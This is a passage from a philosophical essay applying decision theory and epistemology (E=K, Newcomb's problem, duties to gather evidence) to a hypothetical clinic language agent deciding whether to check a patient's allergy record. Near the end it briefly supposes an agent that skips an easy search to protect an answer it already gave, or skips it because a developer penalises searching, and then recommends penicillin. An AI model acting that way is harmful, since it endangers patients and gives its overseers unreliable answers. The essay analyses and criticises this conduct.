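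Something similar happens when an agent searches the store for "Lin tolerated penicillin" and retrieves mostly favourable notes. It may become overconfident if it considers only their contents, but if the query stays in the context window, it can allow for the search's bias towards such notes. Keeping the query doesn't help with a perfect forgery, because the query and the text would be the same if the document were genuine. An agent that took its evidence to be only "this document says that *p*" would avoid the trap with the two documents, but it would also lose the extra evidence that E=K allows when a document is genuine.

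### Newcomb's problem with a stored note

Whether possessing a note reverses a choice can also depend on which decision theory is correct. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that is right 99% of the time presents an agent with two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. The contents are fixed before the agent chooses. Suppose the agent's store contains a conclusive note that the opaque box is full.

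Evidential decision theorists calculate an option's expected utility using the probability of each outcome given that the agent chooses that option. Without the note, choosing only the opaque box is strong evidence that it is full, and choosing both is strong evidence that it is empty. Causal decision theorists consider only what the choice would bring about. Since the choice can't change what is in the boxes, taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. The table gives the expected winnings under each theory. Under the causal theory, these depend on the probability that the opaque box is full, which the table sets at 50% when the agent doesn't have the note.

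| Theory and evidence | Take only the opaque box | Take both |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, without the note | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Evidential, with the note | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Causal, without the note | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Causal, with the note | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

An evidential decision theorist should therefore recommend taking one box if the agent doesn't have the note as evidence and both if it does. If the note is in the store but unread, the narrow and wide views lead to opposite choices. A causal decision theorist recommends taking both boxes either way, and so doesn't need to settle whether the agent has the note as evidence.

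The choice also depends on which proposition the agent has as evidence. The calculation assumes that the evidence is that the box is full. Suppose instead that the evidence is only that a note says the box is full, and that such a note is 25 times as likely to exist if the box is full as if it is empty, the same ratio as for the note in Lin's record. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box is then worth about $999,600 and taking both about $202,600, so the agent should still take only one. The note would reverse the choice only if the ratio were at least about 99,000. A supporter of E=K who accepts evidential decision theory could therefore recommend taking both boxes to an agent that knows the box is full, and taking one to an agent in a similar position that knows only what the note says.

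Suppose the agent knows that the store contains a conclusive note about the opaque box, but not whether the note says "full" or "empty". If it follows the evidential theory and reads the note, it will take both boxes whatever the note says. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The agent should expect $11,000 if it reads the note and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid reading the note, even though the note is free and accurate. An agent that follows the causal theory will take both boxes whether or not it reads the note, so it has no reason to pay for the note or to avoid it.

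Pettigrew reports Michael Nielsen's proof that, within a broad family of decision theories that includes both of these, only causal theories of a particular kind never recommend avoiding free information. This counts in favour of those causal theories if rationality requires Good's theorem to hold, but someone who has already given up the theorem because of externalism can't use this argument.

On the wide view, the agent has whatever evidence is in its store, so it can't avoid the evidence by leaving the note unread. Anyone who defends both the wide view and the evidential theory would have to accept the strange consequence that the agent should already take both boxes because of a note it has never read.

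### Whether an agent ought to search

An agent that skips a check worth 3.6 that costs 1 has made a poor choice, but it is less clear whether its beliefs are also at fault. The philosopher Jane Friedman raises this issue with the example of someone who spends an hour counting the windows of the Chrysler Building. To get the count right, she has to ignore the conversations around her and the conclusions she could draw from what she already knows. Concentrating on the windows seems to be what she should do, yet if people ought to believe whatever they have excellent evidence for, she spends the hour failing to believe things she should.

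McGrath responds that having evidence isn't enough to oblige a person to form the belief that fits it. The obligation also depends on whether the person is motivated or obliged to work out the question. Similarly, 20 retrieved documents might support hundreds of conclusions about the clinic's opening hours and billing codes, and the agent does nothing wrong by not drawing them. But if a doctor asks which drug is safe for Lin, the agent has to work out whether she is allergic, so it must consider the note in its context window.

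McGrath's principle is about evidence the agent already has, so it doesn't determine how hard the agent must look for more. Pettigrew thinks a single norm covers both gathering evidence and responding to it. The agent should gather evidence in the way that maximises expected utility, and condition on what it finds. He counts paying attention as a way of gathering evidence, so the agent should compare the expected utility of rereading page 200 of a long input with that of running a new search. The woman at the Chrysler Building should keep counting as long as that is worth more than attending to anything else.

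Mona Simion, whose view Pettigrew also discusses, argues for a stronger duty. She objects that epistemologists have judged beliefs only by the evidence people have, which excuses those who ignore evidence they should have had. On her view, we can have a duty to believe something if enough undefeated evidence for it is available, whether or not we have collected it. Pettigrew suggests that evidence is available when gathering it would take very little effort compared with the expected benefit. He admits that this needs work for cases where each of many pieces is easy to gather but nobody could gather them all. A language agent with a large store and a search engine is nearly always in this situation.

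The disagreement affects how we should describe an agent that recommends a drug without running an easy search. On Simion's view, the agent's belief may be faulty because it ignored available evidence, while on McGrath's the belief can still be justified if it fits the evidence the agent had. McGrath's description seems better when the agent had no reason to suspect a record existed, because nothing in its evidence counted against its belief. Simion's is more attractive when the agent avoids searching to protect an answer it has already given.

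Even Pettigrew's norm can be too lenient if we apply it using the agent's own values. He discusses a man who has built his identity around denying that humans cause climate change. Changing his mind would be so painful that avoiding the evidence maximises his expected utility. Pettigrew says we can still criticise him by the values he ought to have. A developer could create a similar problem by training the clinic agent with a penalty of 5 for every search. The agent would then be right by its own values to skip a check worth 3.6, even if the real cost to the clinic were only 1 and the agent should have checked by the clinic's values.

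An agent's probabilities can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the clinic agent has searched only for reassuring notes and puts the chance that Lin is allergic at 1%. It will choose penicillin, and by its own calculation a conclusive check is worth only about 1.1. If running the check means a loss of 2, the agent will skip it. Pettigrew suggests that we can also judge this choice using the probabilities the agent would have had if it had gathered evidence properly. If that probability of an allergy is 10%, the check is worth 3.6, and the agent should run it before giving Lin penicillin.
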